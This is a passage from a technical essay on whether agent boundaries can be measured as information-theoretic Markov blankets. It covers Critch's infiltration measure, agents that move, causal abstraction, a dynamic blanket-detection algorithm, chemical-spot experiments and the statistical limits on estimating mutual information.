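Burgess writes that a third party can give an uncontested account of two agents only if it observes them much faster than changes pass between them. This suggests a remedy for the coin world, which is to keep shortening the time step until the extra bit disappears. Observers with different aims could all follow this rule, but they would need to know how fast influence travels.

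However, shorter steps also change the average. If one bit leaks into a system every hour, the average is 1 bit per step with hour-long steps but only about 0.0003 bits per step with one-second steps. A threshold for the average must therefore be defined for a specific length of time.

How leaks are aggregated can even change which of two boundaries is better. The wall that leaks one bit once in a thousand steps has a tenth of the average leak of a wall that leaks 0.01 bits at every step, but a hundred times its maximum leak. The more suitable measure depends on what the observer is worried about. For someone guarding a password, one large leak may do all the damage, while someone studying how well an animal is insulated may care more about the average.

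Critch doesn't say how many bits count as "approximately zero", and no single number would suit every system. The 0.05 bits that get through the hole at q = 0.1 would be trivial for a human brain, but in the coin world they are about 7% of the information that the memory's next state carries about the sensor and the coin. A percentage makes large and small systems easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the threshold. That choice is the least damaging of the five for Critch, because observers with different thresholds can still agree on the number of bits and disagree only about whether to call the result a boundary.

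In a comment under *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Garrabrant wrote that he often complains about models in which a thing persists along a single line of time. He wished Critch's model were slightly different, but wasn't claiming it contained an error. He thinks that time, like boundaries, is mostly about some variables screening off others. If he is right, a theory of boundaries shouldn't start from a ready-made sequence of time steps, so choosing the right step length would not be enough.

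### Variables the observer cannot see

An observer can also get the wrong number because her records leave something out. Suppose the memory's next state depends on the environment's coin, E, and on a second fair coin, K, which is already on the table when the step begins. The memory will hold heads if the two coins differ and tails if they match, which logicians write as V′ = E xor K. Without K, E reveals nothing about V′, because V′ is equally likely to be heads or tails however E lands. With K, E determines V′ completely:

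I(V′;E) = 0 bits, but I(V′;E|K) = 1 bit.

Encryption works the same way. A well-encrypted message looks like noise to anyone who intercepts it without the key, but someone who has the key can read every word.

*The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* discusses a measure that detects this effect, the mutual information shared by all three variables. Unlike the mutual information between two variables, it can be negative. Here it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, because knowing K raises the mutual information between the other two from 0 to 1 bit.

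Critch's definition gives the right answer as long as the observer leaves nothing out. If K belongs to V, A or P, the infiltration formula conditions on it and gives 1 bit. If K belongs to E, then E and K together determine V′, and the formula again gives 1 bit. An observer gets 0 bits only by omitting K, which Critch rules out by requiring the factoring to be bijective. But real observers can't record the complete state of the world. Two of them may follow Critch's instructions equally carefully, and the one who knows about K will report 1 bit while the other reports 0.

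### Whether physics can supply the distribution

Critch could reply that the world has one true distribution over histories, whether or not anyone knows it. The researcher who withdrew the Lenia proposal allowed for this possibility. If physics provides a distribution that any careful observer would reach, the choice of histories is a problem only for invented worlds.

One candidate is the "Mentaculus" of the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer. It combines the laws of physics with a highly ordered starting condition for the universe, and spreads probability evenly over the detailed states compatible with that condition. A reader of *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* was not sure whether the correlations in such a distribution would be enough to recover familiar causes and effects.

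If the Mentaculus is correct, its probabilities don't depend on anyone's opinion. But the universe has many possible histories in which Ann is never born, where a factoring that puts her brain in V makes no sense. To measure her boundary, an observer has to restrict the distribution to histories that contain her, and then decide what else to hold constant, such as whether she lives in a city or on a boat. Critch lets the history start at the "earliest time of interest", but observers may be interested in different times. So physics could fix the probabilities without settling which of them to use. Nobody can calculate with a distribution over the whole universe, so in practice observers will agree on a number only if they share a simpler model.

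The researcher suggested basing the distribution over histories on the stable mechanisms in the world. If a Lenia grid contains a gun that fires in random directions and only a little food, histories with bullets and hunger deserve weight because something in the grid produces them. An empty grid is a poor test because it has no such mechanisms. Histories in which everything decays into noise deserve less weight, since no mechanism arranges the starting states that lead to them.

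This is an improvement because observers can look for a gun and will usually agree on whether there is one. It would also help with the glued coin, since they could check whether a cleaner comes and what she does. But they still have to decide how far from the system to look and how long a mechanism must last to count as stable. If someone installs a gun once a century, an observer who studies millennia would count that as stable, but one who studies a single day would not. Observers can agree on a distribution if they list the same mechanisms, but the mechanisms don't determine which of them belong on the list.

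### Whether interventions can replace the distribution

The researcher's preferred solution was to use interventions, in which an experimenter sets a variable and sees what changes, instead of passive observation. This approach follows *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which looks for agents by testing whether a system adapts when its actions have different consequences.

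Interventions solve the problem of the glued coin. Suppose the sensor shows tails and an experimenter turns the environment's coin from tails to heads. The probability that the memory will next hold heads rises from 0 to q. The result is the same whether the coin normally lies still, lands heads 99% of the time or is fair, so two experimenters who disagree about the history distribution will find the same hole.

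But a real environment has more than one coin, and the experimenter may want to summarise its effects in a single number. She then has to decide how much weight to give each setting, so she is again choosing a distribution. For example, if she sets both the sensor and the coin by fair flips, she gets the original formula, h(q/2) − h(q)/2. When a participant in the discussion asked how mutual information and causation were related, the researcher guessed that boundaries would need a separate measure for each.

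Interventions can also miss an influence when another variable is hidden. In the xor example, an experimenter who doesn't know about K can turn E over repeatedly, and the memory will still hold heads half the time. She'll detect E's influence only if she also finds K and holds it constant.

More basically, nobody can intervene on a variable before deciding what the variable is. Kenton and colleagues state this as an assumption: a causal model needs a specified procedure for measuring and setting each of its variables. *Discovering Agents* therefore can't remove the choice of factoring on its own. Two days before withdrawing the proposal, the same researcher examined this problem in *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*

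The post's main example is a set of studies on whether cholesterol causes heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which in the example have opposite effects on the heart. Experimenters who raise the total through LDL will therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who raise it through HDL. Both groups could describe their intervention as "raise cholesterol", but that instruction doesn't specify which kind. If the studies treat LDL and HDL as separate variables, the contradiction disappears.

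The post then explains a test by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) for whether a detailed model and a coarser one are consistent. They are consistent if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then making the corresponding coarse intervention. Every coarse intervention must also be possible in the detailed model. Total cholesterol fails this test for heart disease, but it could pass for a disease that depends only on the total.

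Applied to boundaries, the test would rule out factorings whose parts have no consistent effects. For example, "make Ann's surroundings louder" is a poor intervention if music and a fire alarm affect her differently. But the test assumes that we already trust the detailed model. The post acknowledges that this could lead to an endless series of models, and stops the series at physics or, for a program, at the computation itself. The test also doesn't select a single coarse model, since many may be consistent with the same physics. So, given a detailed model, whether a factoring passes doesn't depend on the observer, but the choice among those that pass may.

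One reader of that post thought the problem was a main reason this kind of causal model probably won't be a good mathematical framework for agency. Another replied that any claim about what would happen if something were different has the same problem. Such a claim can come true in many ways, and we have no principled method for weighting them.

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* goes further and argues that no formal method can validate a choice of variables. The comments discuss whether unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns without labels from people, could be an exception. The reply was that people still choose the data, how to represent them and what kinds of pattern the algorithm may find, and that they judge those choices by checking the results against cases where they already know what looks right. The same applies to a network that learns a factoring,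 since the researcher would have counted it a success if it picked out the glider and a failure if it picked out an empty patch.

The post recommends that researchers use variables that are subjective but reproducible, publish how they define and label each one, and check samples by hand, so that others can repeat or dispute the work. Someone who reports Ann's infiltration could likewise publish the factoring, the time step, the situations included and the way of averaging. Anyone who accepted those choices could repeat the count and should get the same number. This would make boundaries intersubjectively observable, as Critch claimed, but only among observers who share a model. People who study preferences can also publish their assumptions about how choices reveal what someone wants.

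## Whether a Markov blanket can follow an agent that moves

The sensor, memory and lamp in the coin world stay in place, so an observer who has found them can keep measuring the same variables. But animals move, and where they go depends on what happens to them. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) presented an argument by Sam Eisenstat, a fellow AI safety researcher, that no Markov blanket can follow such an agent. Demski agreed with Bruineberg and colleagues' criticism of Friston, but thought there was a simpler reason why blankets could not mark agents' boundaries.

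The argument starts from a graph model in which each node is a variable and arrows show which variables directly affect which others. In a model close to physics, a node might represent the contents of one small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these nodes. An observer can easily draw one around an agent that sits still. She can also draw one around an agent that travels along a fixed route, because the set can include nodes for different regions at different moments.

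A Markov blanket can't follow a moving agent once the agent reacts to its surroundings. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* uses the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. The model has to include both hops. If the blanket surrounds both paths, it contains empty air, because the grasshopper takes only one. If it surrounds only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be, the grasshopper leaves it at the first hop.

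Demski called it a mathematical error to identify the grasshopper's blanket by waiting to see which way it goes. Whether a set of nodes is a blanket depends on the probabilities in the model before anyone learns the values. To someone who already knew every value, no variable could provide information about another, so every set of nodes would be a blanket.

The observer could instead build a model with one node for the agent at each moment, or one for each of its neurons, wherever the agent is. But she can build such a model only if she can already pick out the agent, so she doesn't need a blanket to find it.

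### An agent with two places to go

A very small world shows where the argument succeeds. A fair coin sets an agent's memory to 0 or 1. A random signal then sends the agent to the left or right cell with equal probability, and the other cell stays empty. Someone then goes to the agent's cell and copies its memory into a ledger. The coin and the ledger share 1 bit of information, all of which travels inside the agent. So any set of cells that contains the whole agent should screen off the coin from the ledger.

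| What the observer knows | Bits the coin still tells her about the ledger | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cell | 1 | The agent is missing |
| The left cell | 0.5 | The agent is missing half the time |
| The right cell | 0.5 | The agent is missing half the time |
| Both cells | 0 | One cell is always empty |
| The content of the occupied cell | 0 | Nothing |

An observer who knows only the left cell finds the memory there half the time. The other half she finds nothing, and learning the coin's result would give her a full bit, so the result adds 0.5 bits on average. Both cells together screen off the coin, but they always include a cell that isn't part of the agent, and they also reveal the signal. Each fixed set of cells therefore fails, as Eisenstat argued. The content of the occupied cell, a variable that is either 0 or 1, screens off the coin and reveals nothing about where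 the agent went.

Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, had already rejected fixed sets of variables for a similar reason. He argued that a definition must not rule out anything that some agents do. A glider in a cellular automaton crosses one part of the grid in one possible history and a different part in another. Real animals probably vary in the same way. If two identical aquariums contain one fish each, the laws of physics would allow either fish to be at the other's position within its own tank. A fixed set of variables can cover different regions at different times, but not in different histories. Tracking particles instead of regions doesn't help much, because a living cell replaces its molecules, and which ones it takes in depends on what it encounters.

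Biehl proposed identifying agents with patterns instead. A pattern is a set of particular variables with particular values. In the two-cell world, the agent can form four patterns, such as "memory 1 in the left cell". This definition allows an agent to move, but a pattern is a single outcome, while mutual information is a relation between variables. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, distinguished actions that change only the values in the regions an agent occupies from actions that change which regions it occupies. They noted that nobody had yet worked out information measures for the second kind. An observer who identifies agents with patterns therefore can't simply count bits as Critch does.

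### Blankets that are not sets of nodes

In a reply to Demski's post, Wentworth said that its notion of a Markov blanket was too narrow. He called a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two a *structural* Markov blanket. He expected the relevant notion for finding agents to be more general, with a blanket being any random variable that, once known, makes two parts of the world independent of each other. A random variable can be any function of the world's state, so the content of the occupied cell qualifies even though no node in the original model contains it.

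Demski accepted this and marked his post as no longer endorsed. He explained that he had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

Wentworth then defended part of Eisenstat's argument. He argued that to know which function of the variables is the agent's blanket, we presumably must already know where the agent will be. He still thought that the boundaries of agents are basically Markov blankets, but he granted that the simplest version of the theory leaves out something about where the agent is.

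Demski was not convinced by the second step. He pointed out that someone who doesn't know where the skin is could still know that its temperature, lighting and similar variables make up a blanket. The two-cell world supports his point, since the content of the occupied cell is well defined even for an observer who doesn't know which cell is occupied.

But she has to be able to recognise an occupied cell. Suppose each cell displays only 0 or 1, and the air in the empty cell produces either digit at random. If both cells show the same digit, she knows what the agent remembers, but if they differ, she can't tell which digit is the memory. Conditioning on both cells therefore still leaves 0.5 bits of mutual information between the coin and the ledger, which she can remove only by learning where the agent is.

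### Whether such a blanket has inputs and outputs

According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions. A blanket made of nodes in a causal graph comes with arrows that show which way influence runs. Critch needs these arrows to tell the active boundary from the passive one, but an arbitrary function of the world's state doesn't have them.

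In the two-cell world, you can't tell from the bits alone what is a channel from the coin to the ledger. Suppose someone photocopies the ledger. Once you have read the photocopy, you can learn nothing more about the ledger from the coin, so the photocopy screens off the coin as well as the agent's memory does. But only the memory is a channel, so altering it before anyone reads it changes the ledger, while altering the photocopy doesn't.

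Another commenter thought Critch's definition could already handle movement. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundary as a function of the world's complete state, and this function could return a list of zeros and ones marking which regions the boundary currently occupies. The commenter added that if a model has the same local rules everywhere, there is no reason to expect an agent in any particular place until someone looks at the actual values.

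Demski doubted that Critch's boundary was a Markov blanket, because Critch wants only approximate separation, but he said he might be missing something. He also asked what conditional independence would mean if the choice of variables depended on the state of the world. He guessed that the suggestion would turn out to be equivalent to Wentworth's.

If the two-cell world always contains exactly one agent, his guess is right. The cells then have four possible states, and each state matches exactly one combination of memory and location. An observer can put the memory in V and the location in A, which satisfies Critch's requirement that a factoring be bijective. This V is the content of the occupied cell. The location, which Wentworth thought the theory had left out, is now its own variable.

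However, a physical model would normally allow each cell to be empty, contain a 0 or contain a 1, whatever the other cell contains. The cells then have nine states. In a bijective factoring, the numbers of values that V, A, P and E can take must multiply to nine. Two does not divide nine, so none of these parts can be the memory bit. "The occupied cell" also has no clear meaning in five of the nine states, where both cells are empty or both are full. In this example, Critch's factoring can follow the agent only if the observer already knows that there is exactly one agent.

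### Causal abstraction as a repair

One participant in the discussion proposed recovering the causal arrows through causal abstraction. This method maps the states of a detailed causal model to those of a coarser one and requires their interventions to match, as in Rubenstein and colleagues' test. The blanket could then be a complicated function of many physical variables and still have causes and effects, because each intervention on it would correspond to a possible intervention on those variables.

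*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines abstraction so that the map between states also determines the map between interventions, without requiring a probability distribution. This would help Critch, because two observers could check whether an abstraction holds without first agreeing on a distribution over histories.

But a moving agent complicates the match. Suppose an experimenter wants to set the agent's memory to 1 without moving the agent. Writing 1 in the left cell works if the agent is there, but otherwise creates a second agent. Specifying the content of both cells also fixes the agent's location. She needs the instruction "write 1 in whichever cell is occupied". *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) mentions the related difficulty that some detailed interventions amount to only part of a coarse one.

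Whether the theory allows this instruction depends on how strict the abstraction is. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the common idea that each coarse variable summarises its own cluster of detailed variables. The memory and the location don't fit this idea. An observer may need either cell to work out the memory, so the memory has no cluster separate from the location's.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a looser kind of causal abstraction that researchers use for neural networks. The researcher translates the network's state into new variables with a one-to-one map, changes one variable, and translates the result back. In the two-cell world with one agent, the experimenter can translate the cells into memory and location, set the memory to 1, and translate back. This changes the agent's memory without moving it, so causal abstraction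 does solve the problem in this example.

But someone has to choose the map, and without limits on that choice, any network can match any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a cup to ..." with the right name. The researchers inserted internal values from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With a flexible enough map, it did 100% of the time. An observer who may use any map could therefore find the causal structure of an agent in a system that contains no agent.

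Limiting the maps might solve this. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough once a model had been trained longer, which suggests that the complexity of the map is some evidence of what the model has learned. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2024) describes the world by a set of independent factors instead of a causal graph, and records which factors each variable depends on. The paper shows that a graph generally can't represent all the independences between variables if some are functions of others, as the position of an object in a photograph is a function of the pixels.

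In the two-cell world, the factors are the coin and the signal. The memory depends only on the coin and the location only on the signal, while the content of the left cell depends on both. By this standard, the memory of a moving agent is a simpler variable than the content of a fixed place. But any set of probabilities can be described with a single factor, and often in many other ways, so the observer still has to choose the factors.

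### The search for the right function

Wentworth's general notion gives the observer more candidates to check. Two cells have only four subsets, but if there is exactly one agent, she can group the four states of the cells in fifteen ways, and each grouping is a possible variable. Four of these variables screen off the coin from the ledger, and only one of them, the content of the occupied cell, carries no information about where the agent went. Anyone who checks all fifteen with the same probabilities will find that same variable, whatever they want or believe about agents.

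If the cells have nine possible states, there are 21,147 ways to group those states, and a real forest has far too many states for anyone to check every grouping. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which lets the blanket move, notes that even searching for sets of nodes is NP-hard when the blanket does not move, so no known method is fast in every case as the system grows.

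The observer also has to decide what the blanket should separate. The search above was for something that separates the coin from the ledger. If she looks instead for what separates the signal from a later photograph of the agent's position, the simplest answer is the location, and the memory is irrelevant.

Observers who search separately may still reach the same answer. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two observers who make the same predictions about the same data but explain them with different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one observer's hidden variables are guaranteed to be functions of the other's. If the data are the coin and the ledger, the conditions require that the two be independent given the hidden variable, and that its value can be worked out from either one alone. The agent's memory meets both conditions, but the content of both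 cells together meets only the first, because neither the coin nor the ledger reveals where the agent went.

This is good evidence that observers with different models can agree on a blanket that no node contains. However, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the observers already agree on the data and the predictions. The result also identifies a piece of information, not the object that carries it. The photocopy contains the same bit as the memory, so it meets the same conditions.

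The blanket of a moving agent may therefore be a fact about the world, but an observer can't find it just by counting bits. She has to propose functions of the world's state and test them, much as she would propose explanations of why Ann drinks tea. Critch's position still has one advantage, because bit counts can show that a proposal is wrong. In the two-cell world they rule out eleven of the fifteen groupings, while Ann's choices alone can't rule out any account of what she wants.

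## Whether boundaries can be measured in practice

The probabilities in the two-cell world were given, but someone studying a real pond has to estimate them from records of what happened there. Critch says observers can often check a boundary in such cases by counting bits, but few people have tried it. The researcher who planned to train a neural network on Lenia patterns withdrew the plan before building anything. Others have proposed a procedure for finding individuals in data, written an algorithm that labels boundaries in simulations, and measured the bits that a boundary leaves unexplained in a simulated chemical reaction.

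### Growing a system one variable at a time

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find living individuals without knowing what kind of life to expect. The visitors would start with a set of measurements over time, such as chemical concentrations or the firing rates of neurons. They would put some of these variables into the system, S, and the rest into the environment, E. Then they would ask how much the present reveals about the system's next state, S′:

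I(S′; S,E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S).

Autonomy, I(S′; S), is the number of bits that the system's present state provides about its next state. Non-closure, I(S′; E | S), is the number of additional bits that the environment provides about that next state once the system's present state is known. High autonomy suggests that the system is an individual, and high non-closure suggests that the observer has picked the wrong unit.

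Non-closure resembles Critch's infiltration but has no separate term for a boundary, so it counts everything that enters, including what comes through the passive boundary, which infiltration leaves out. It therefore measures how much a boundary keeps out, which Critch's formulas do not. But it also gives an animal with good eyes a worse score, because good eyes let in more information.

To find an individual, the observer moves variables from the environment into the system, one at a time. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, she has reason to keep the new variable. She stops when a larger system would predict its future no better. In the coin world without a hole, if she starts with the memory, the numbers are:

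| System | Autonomy (bits) | Non-closure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0 | 1 |
| Memory and sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Memory, sensor and lamp | 2 | 1 |
| Memory, sensor, lamp and coin | 3 | 0 |

Autonomy rises at every step, but non-closure falls only when the observer adds the coin to the system. Only that step passes both tests, and it leaves no boundary because the system then contains the whole world.

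Non-closure stays at 1 bit when she adds the sensor because two changes cancel. The sensor's information about the memory is now inside the system, which removes 1 bit. But the sensor's next state now has to be predicted too, and the coin, which is still outside, provides 1 bit about it. Adding the coin reduces non-closure to 0 because nothing left outside provides any further information.

Krakauer and colleagues prove that autonomy never falls as the system grows. They expect that adding a second person's limbs to an individual would probably not help to predict that individual. This is plausible, but their formula measures how well the enlarged system predicts itself, and the limbs' current positions help to predict their next ones. Autonomy can therefore rise even when the observer adds something unrelated, so she has to use non-closure to decide where to stop.

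The total can also be split in another way:

I(S′; S,E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E).

Suppose a flower is open at noon and closed at midnight, and an observer has an equal number of records from each time. The flower's present state and the sun's position each predict the flower's next state perfectly. The original split gives the flower 1 bit of autonomy, while the alternative gives the whole bit to the sun. Krakauer and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the system carries information about its surroundings. The observer can't tell from the records whether the flower has an internal clock or just follows the light, but could find out by putting it in a dark room.

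The procedure also needs variables, a level of detail and a time scale to start from. Krakauer and colleagues admit that they assumed accurate measurements at suitable scales. They doubt that anyone can know the right variables and scales in advance, and hope that finding clear individuals will help to justify the ones chosen.

### Labels that move with the object

The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* starts with measurements of many small elements over time, without a list of which elements belong together. It describes the world with three sets of hidden variables, for the environment, the boundary and the inside of an object. The equations set direct effects between the environment and the inside to zero, so the two can affect each other only through the boundary.

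Each element also has a label for the set of hidden variables it currently follows. The label can change at every time step, but it can't switch directly between inside and environment. A molecule that leaves a cell must therefore count as part of the boundary on its way out. Because labels can change, an object can move through a medium or replace its material and remain the same object.

The algorithm has to work out both the labels and the hidden variables. It estimates the labels from its current guess about the hidden variables, then revises that guess using the new labels. After repeating these steps, it adjusts the equations. Different runs can end with different labels, so the researchers ran the algorithm at least ten times on each test and kept the run with the highest score. The score is higher for a closer fit to the data and lower for greater complexity.

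One test used Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings into one end makes a ball fly up at the other. An older method with a fixed boundary always found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. The boundary then consisted of balls that had just gained speed in a collision, so it was empty most of the time. The next most common result labelled the still balls as the boundary, the moving ball on one side as the object, and the moving ball on the other side as the environment.

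The algorithm received the temperature, fuel and oxidiser levels at 200 places in a simulated burning fuse. It usually labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. In some runs it instead labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but those runs scored lower.

Another test tracked a single point moving along a chaotic path called the Lorenz attractor, which switches between two loops. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one loop, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. The data contained nothing else for the point to be separate from, so these labels describe phases of its movement.

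The last test used Particle Lenia, in which simulated particles attract and repel each other and can gather into something like a cell. The researchers allowed the algorithm up to eleven objects, and it used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. A biologist would probably treat the two membranes as a single membrane at different stages.

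These results show that an algorithm can follow a moving boundary without a person marking it first. But the algorithm doesn't measure how well a boundary separates two sides. Its equations assume perfect separation by setting some terms to zero, and the researchers compare whole models by their scores. They also chose the measurements, the number of hidden variables and the maximum number of objects, and assumed that the hidden variables change linearly. They warn that the current version isn't reliable for prediction.

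*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* accepts that Markov blankets alone can't identify objects, because every element of a system has one at every moment. It therefore also uses Occam's razor to choose the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. It claims only that good labels help an observer predict and summarise what happens, not that the labelled objects have any deeper reality. It also aims for labels that largely agree with human intuition, so people's existing idea of an object serves as another standard.

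Choosing the simplest model seems to settle more about boundaries than about preferences, since it narrowed the cradle to two sensible answers and favoured the flame over the burned fuse. With a single object, however, the equations are symmetric between inside and environment, so swapping the two labels gives an equally simple model. An observer still has to decide which side is the object, just as she has to decide whether Ann wants tea or perversely avoids coffee.

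### Counting the bits around a chemical spot

Pearson (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* The Gray-Scott model simulates two chemicals that react and spread across a surface. One chemical, the activator, makes more of itself by consuming the other, the substrate. At some settings, the activator gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. Pearson ran the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points and could read the concentration at every point, which nobody can do with a living cell.

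Software first found the spots by their shape. It separated areas with a lot of activator from the background, marked the peaks and drew a line wherever two spots met. The count of bits therefore only tested edges that the software had already drawn. The inside was the average amount of activator in a spot's core, and the outside was the average in a ring 24 grid points wide around it. The candidate blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical that diffuses across the edge.

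Friston's theory requires three conditions, and Pearson tested each one:

- **The boundary should change slowly.** A typical spot moved by about 3% of its radius in the time that the background chemicals take to settle. But the strict version of the condition compares the boundary with both sides. The flux changed more slowly than the inside but not more slowly than the outside, so the result was unclear.
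- **Exchange should have a direction.** Substrate flowed in and activator flowed out in all of about 96,000 observations. This is weak evidence, because the software had picked out the spots as places with much activator and little substrate, and chemicals diffuse from high to low concentrations.
- **Inside and outside should be independent, given the boundary.** This condition failed.

Before accounting for the boundary, the inside and outside shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the flux were a Markov blanket, this would drop to zero once the flux was known. Instead, it rose to 0.130 nats, a 73% increase. To check that this wasn't due to chance, Pearson shuffled the outside values among spots with similar fluxes, which should make no difference if the flux screens off the outside. The real value was 21 to 32 standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

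Conditioning on the flux raises the measured dependence for the same reason that two independent coin tosses become informative about each other once you know whether they match. Diffusion depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so if you know the difference and one concentration, you can work out the other. Statisticians call such a joint effect a collider. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge as the blanket instead, the dependence fell to 0.061 nats, 19% less than without any blanket. Flux and concentration both seem like reasonable descriptions of the same edge, yet the choice between them determines whether the measured dependence rises or falls.

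A simpler test that detects only linear correlation would have given a more favourable answer, with the flux removing 38 to 40% of what the inside and outside had in common. Two observers could therefore use the same spots, edges and fluxes and still disagree about whether the flux separates the two sides at all, if only one of them relied on this simpler test.

Pearson then tried a thicker boundary, a band of the surrounding chemicals together with the flux, and measured the dependence between the inside and whatever lay beyond the band. For comparison, he repeated this with disks of the same size in places where there was no spot. The results in nats were:

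| Width of the band (grid points) | None (flux alone) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a spot | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Around an empty place | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

(The true values can't be negative, so the negative numbers are estimation errors. The value for flux alone is higher than 0.130 because he calculated the outside average differently here.)

A band about as wide as a spot's radius separates the inside from what lies beyond the band, but an even thinner band is enough in an empty place. As with the square patches in a cellular automaton, the separation arises because chemicals affect only their neighbours, and it does not show where a spot is. The only difference is that the dependence reaches about 8 grid points further around a spot than in an empty place. Pearson concludes that no thin boundary he tested is an effective blanket, but doesn't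 claim that no blanket exists.

The study does not measure infiltration. Critch asks whether the outside helps predict the next state of the inside, while Pearson compares the two sides at the same instant. As *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* notes, a system can have a boundary through which all influence passes and still fail the test at a single instant. For example, a warm boundary may heat both sides, which will still resemble each other after it cools. So the 0.130 nats do not imply that any influence bypassed the edge of a spot.

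Replacing the boundary with an average can create dependence between the inside and outside, because information that crossed through the omitted details will seem to have gone around the boundary. An observer who records a boundary too coarsely may therefore report a leak where there is none. Averaging the inside and outside instead can only hide dependence between them.

### Why a result near zero is hard to trust

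Pearson used averages partly because his estimator becomes much less accurate as the number of variables grows. Anyone who wants to show that a boundary leaks almost nothing faces the same problem.

Suppose a wall leaks one bit at random about once in a thousand steps. Someone who watches for 500 steps has a 61% chance of seeing no leak, in which case her record will look just like that of a perfect wall. Coincidence can also make independent things seem connected, since two independent coins may match four times in a row. These errors hardly matter when the true number of leaked bits is large, but they can exceed that number when it is close to zero.

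Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, calculated how many records are enough to tell a conditional mutual information of zero from one of at least ε when every variable has a finite number of possible values. If the inside and outside each have two values and the boundary has d, this number grows roughly as d^(7/8)/ε over a wide range of cases. Detecting a leak half as large therefore takes twice as many records, and adding eight on/off features to the boundary multiplies the number by 128. Seyfried and colleagues suspect that no method can do much better, but have proved this only for some cases.

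Some of this difficulty arises because an observer has to see the same boundary state more than once. To find out whether the outside matters once the boundary is known, the observer has to compare moments when the boundary was the same but the outside was different. A boundary with 30 on/off features has over a billion possible states. If they are all equally likely, only about one in a thousand of a million records will share its boundary state with another record. A state that occurs only once contributes 0 bits when the formula is applied directly to the observed frequencies. The result will therefore be close to zero whether or not the boundary leaks.

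Guaranteeing a precise estimate of mutual information takes many records, even for very simple variables. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula that holds for any probabilities, as long as the number of possible values is known. For two yes/no variables, it requires about 113,000 records to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 0.14 bits of the truth. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a typical estimate will be closer. But the number of records grows with the product of the numbers of values each variable can take, and the formula doesn't include a boundary.

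Large amounts of information are difficult for another reason. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that report a minimum, such as "these variables share at least 20 bits", and are right 99% of the time whatever the probabilities are. They prove that, with N ≥ 50 records, such a method will almost always report a minimum no higher than

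2 ln N + 5 nats.

With a million records, this is about 47 bits. To guarantee 100 bits, an observer would need more than 90 trillion records.

The proof relies on events too rare to appear twice in a sample. If someone draws a thousand numbered tickets from a barrel and all are different, the barrel may contain ten million tickets or infinitely many. The draws look the same either way, so she can't use them to guarantee that the barrel holds more information than ten million tickets would allow. The same limit applies to mutual information, because two variables can't share more information than either contains.

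This limit affects Krakauer and colleagues more than Critch. An animal's autonomy could be far above 47 bits, but no one could guarantee this from a realistic number of records without further assumptions. An observer can show that a wall leaks by establishing a small minimum above zero, but showing that it doesn't leak requires a maximum close to zero, which a guaranteed minimum cannot provide. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that has no guarantee but can still give realistic results for large amounts of information.

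### When no test can detect a leak

The results so far mostly show that observers need more data, but there is a harder limit when a boundary variable is continuous, such as a temperature or a voltage. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the leak-free world is like, it will also detect a real leak at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no better at detecting leaks than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

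Their proof hides one variable in the distant digits of another. Suppose a wall has a hole, and the inside reacts to the outside in ways the sensor's reading does not explain. Now suppose a second wall has no hole, but its sensor's reading records the outside from the twentieth digit onwards, and the inside reacts to those digits. All the influence passes through the second wall's sensor, so its boundary is perfect. But an instrument that shows only the first ten digits will produce the same data for both walls. A test that rarely gives a false alarm for the perfect wall will therefore rarely detect the hole in the other.

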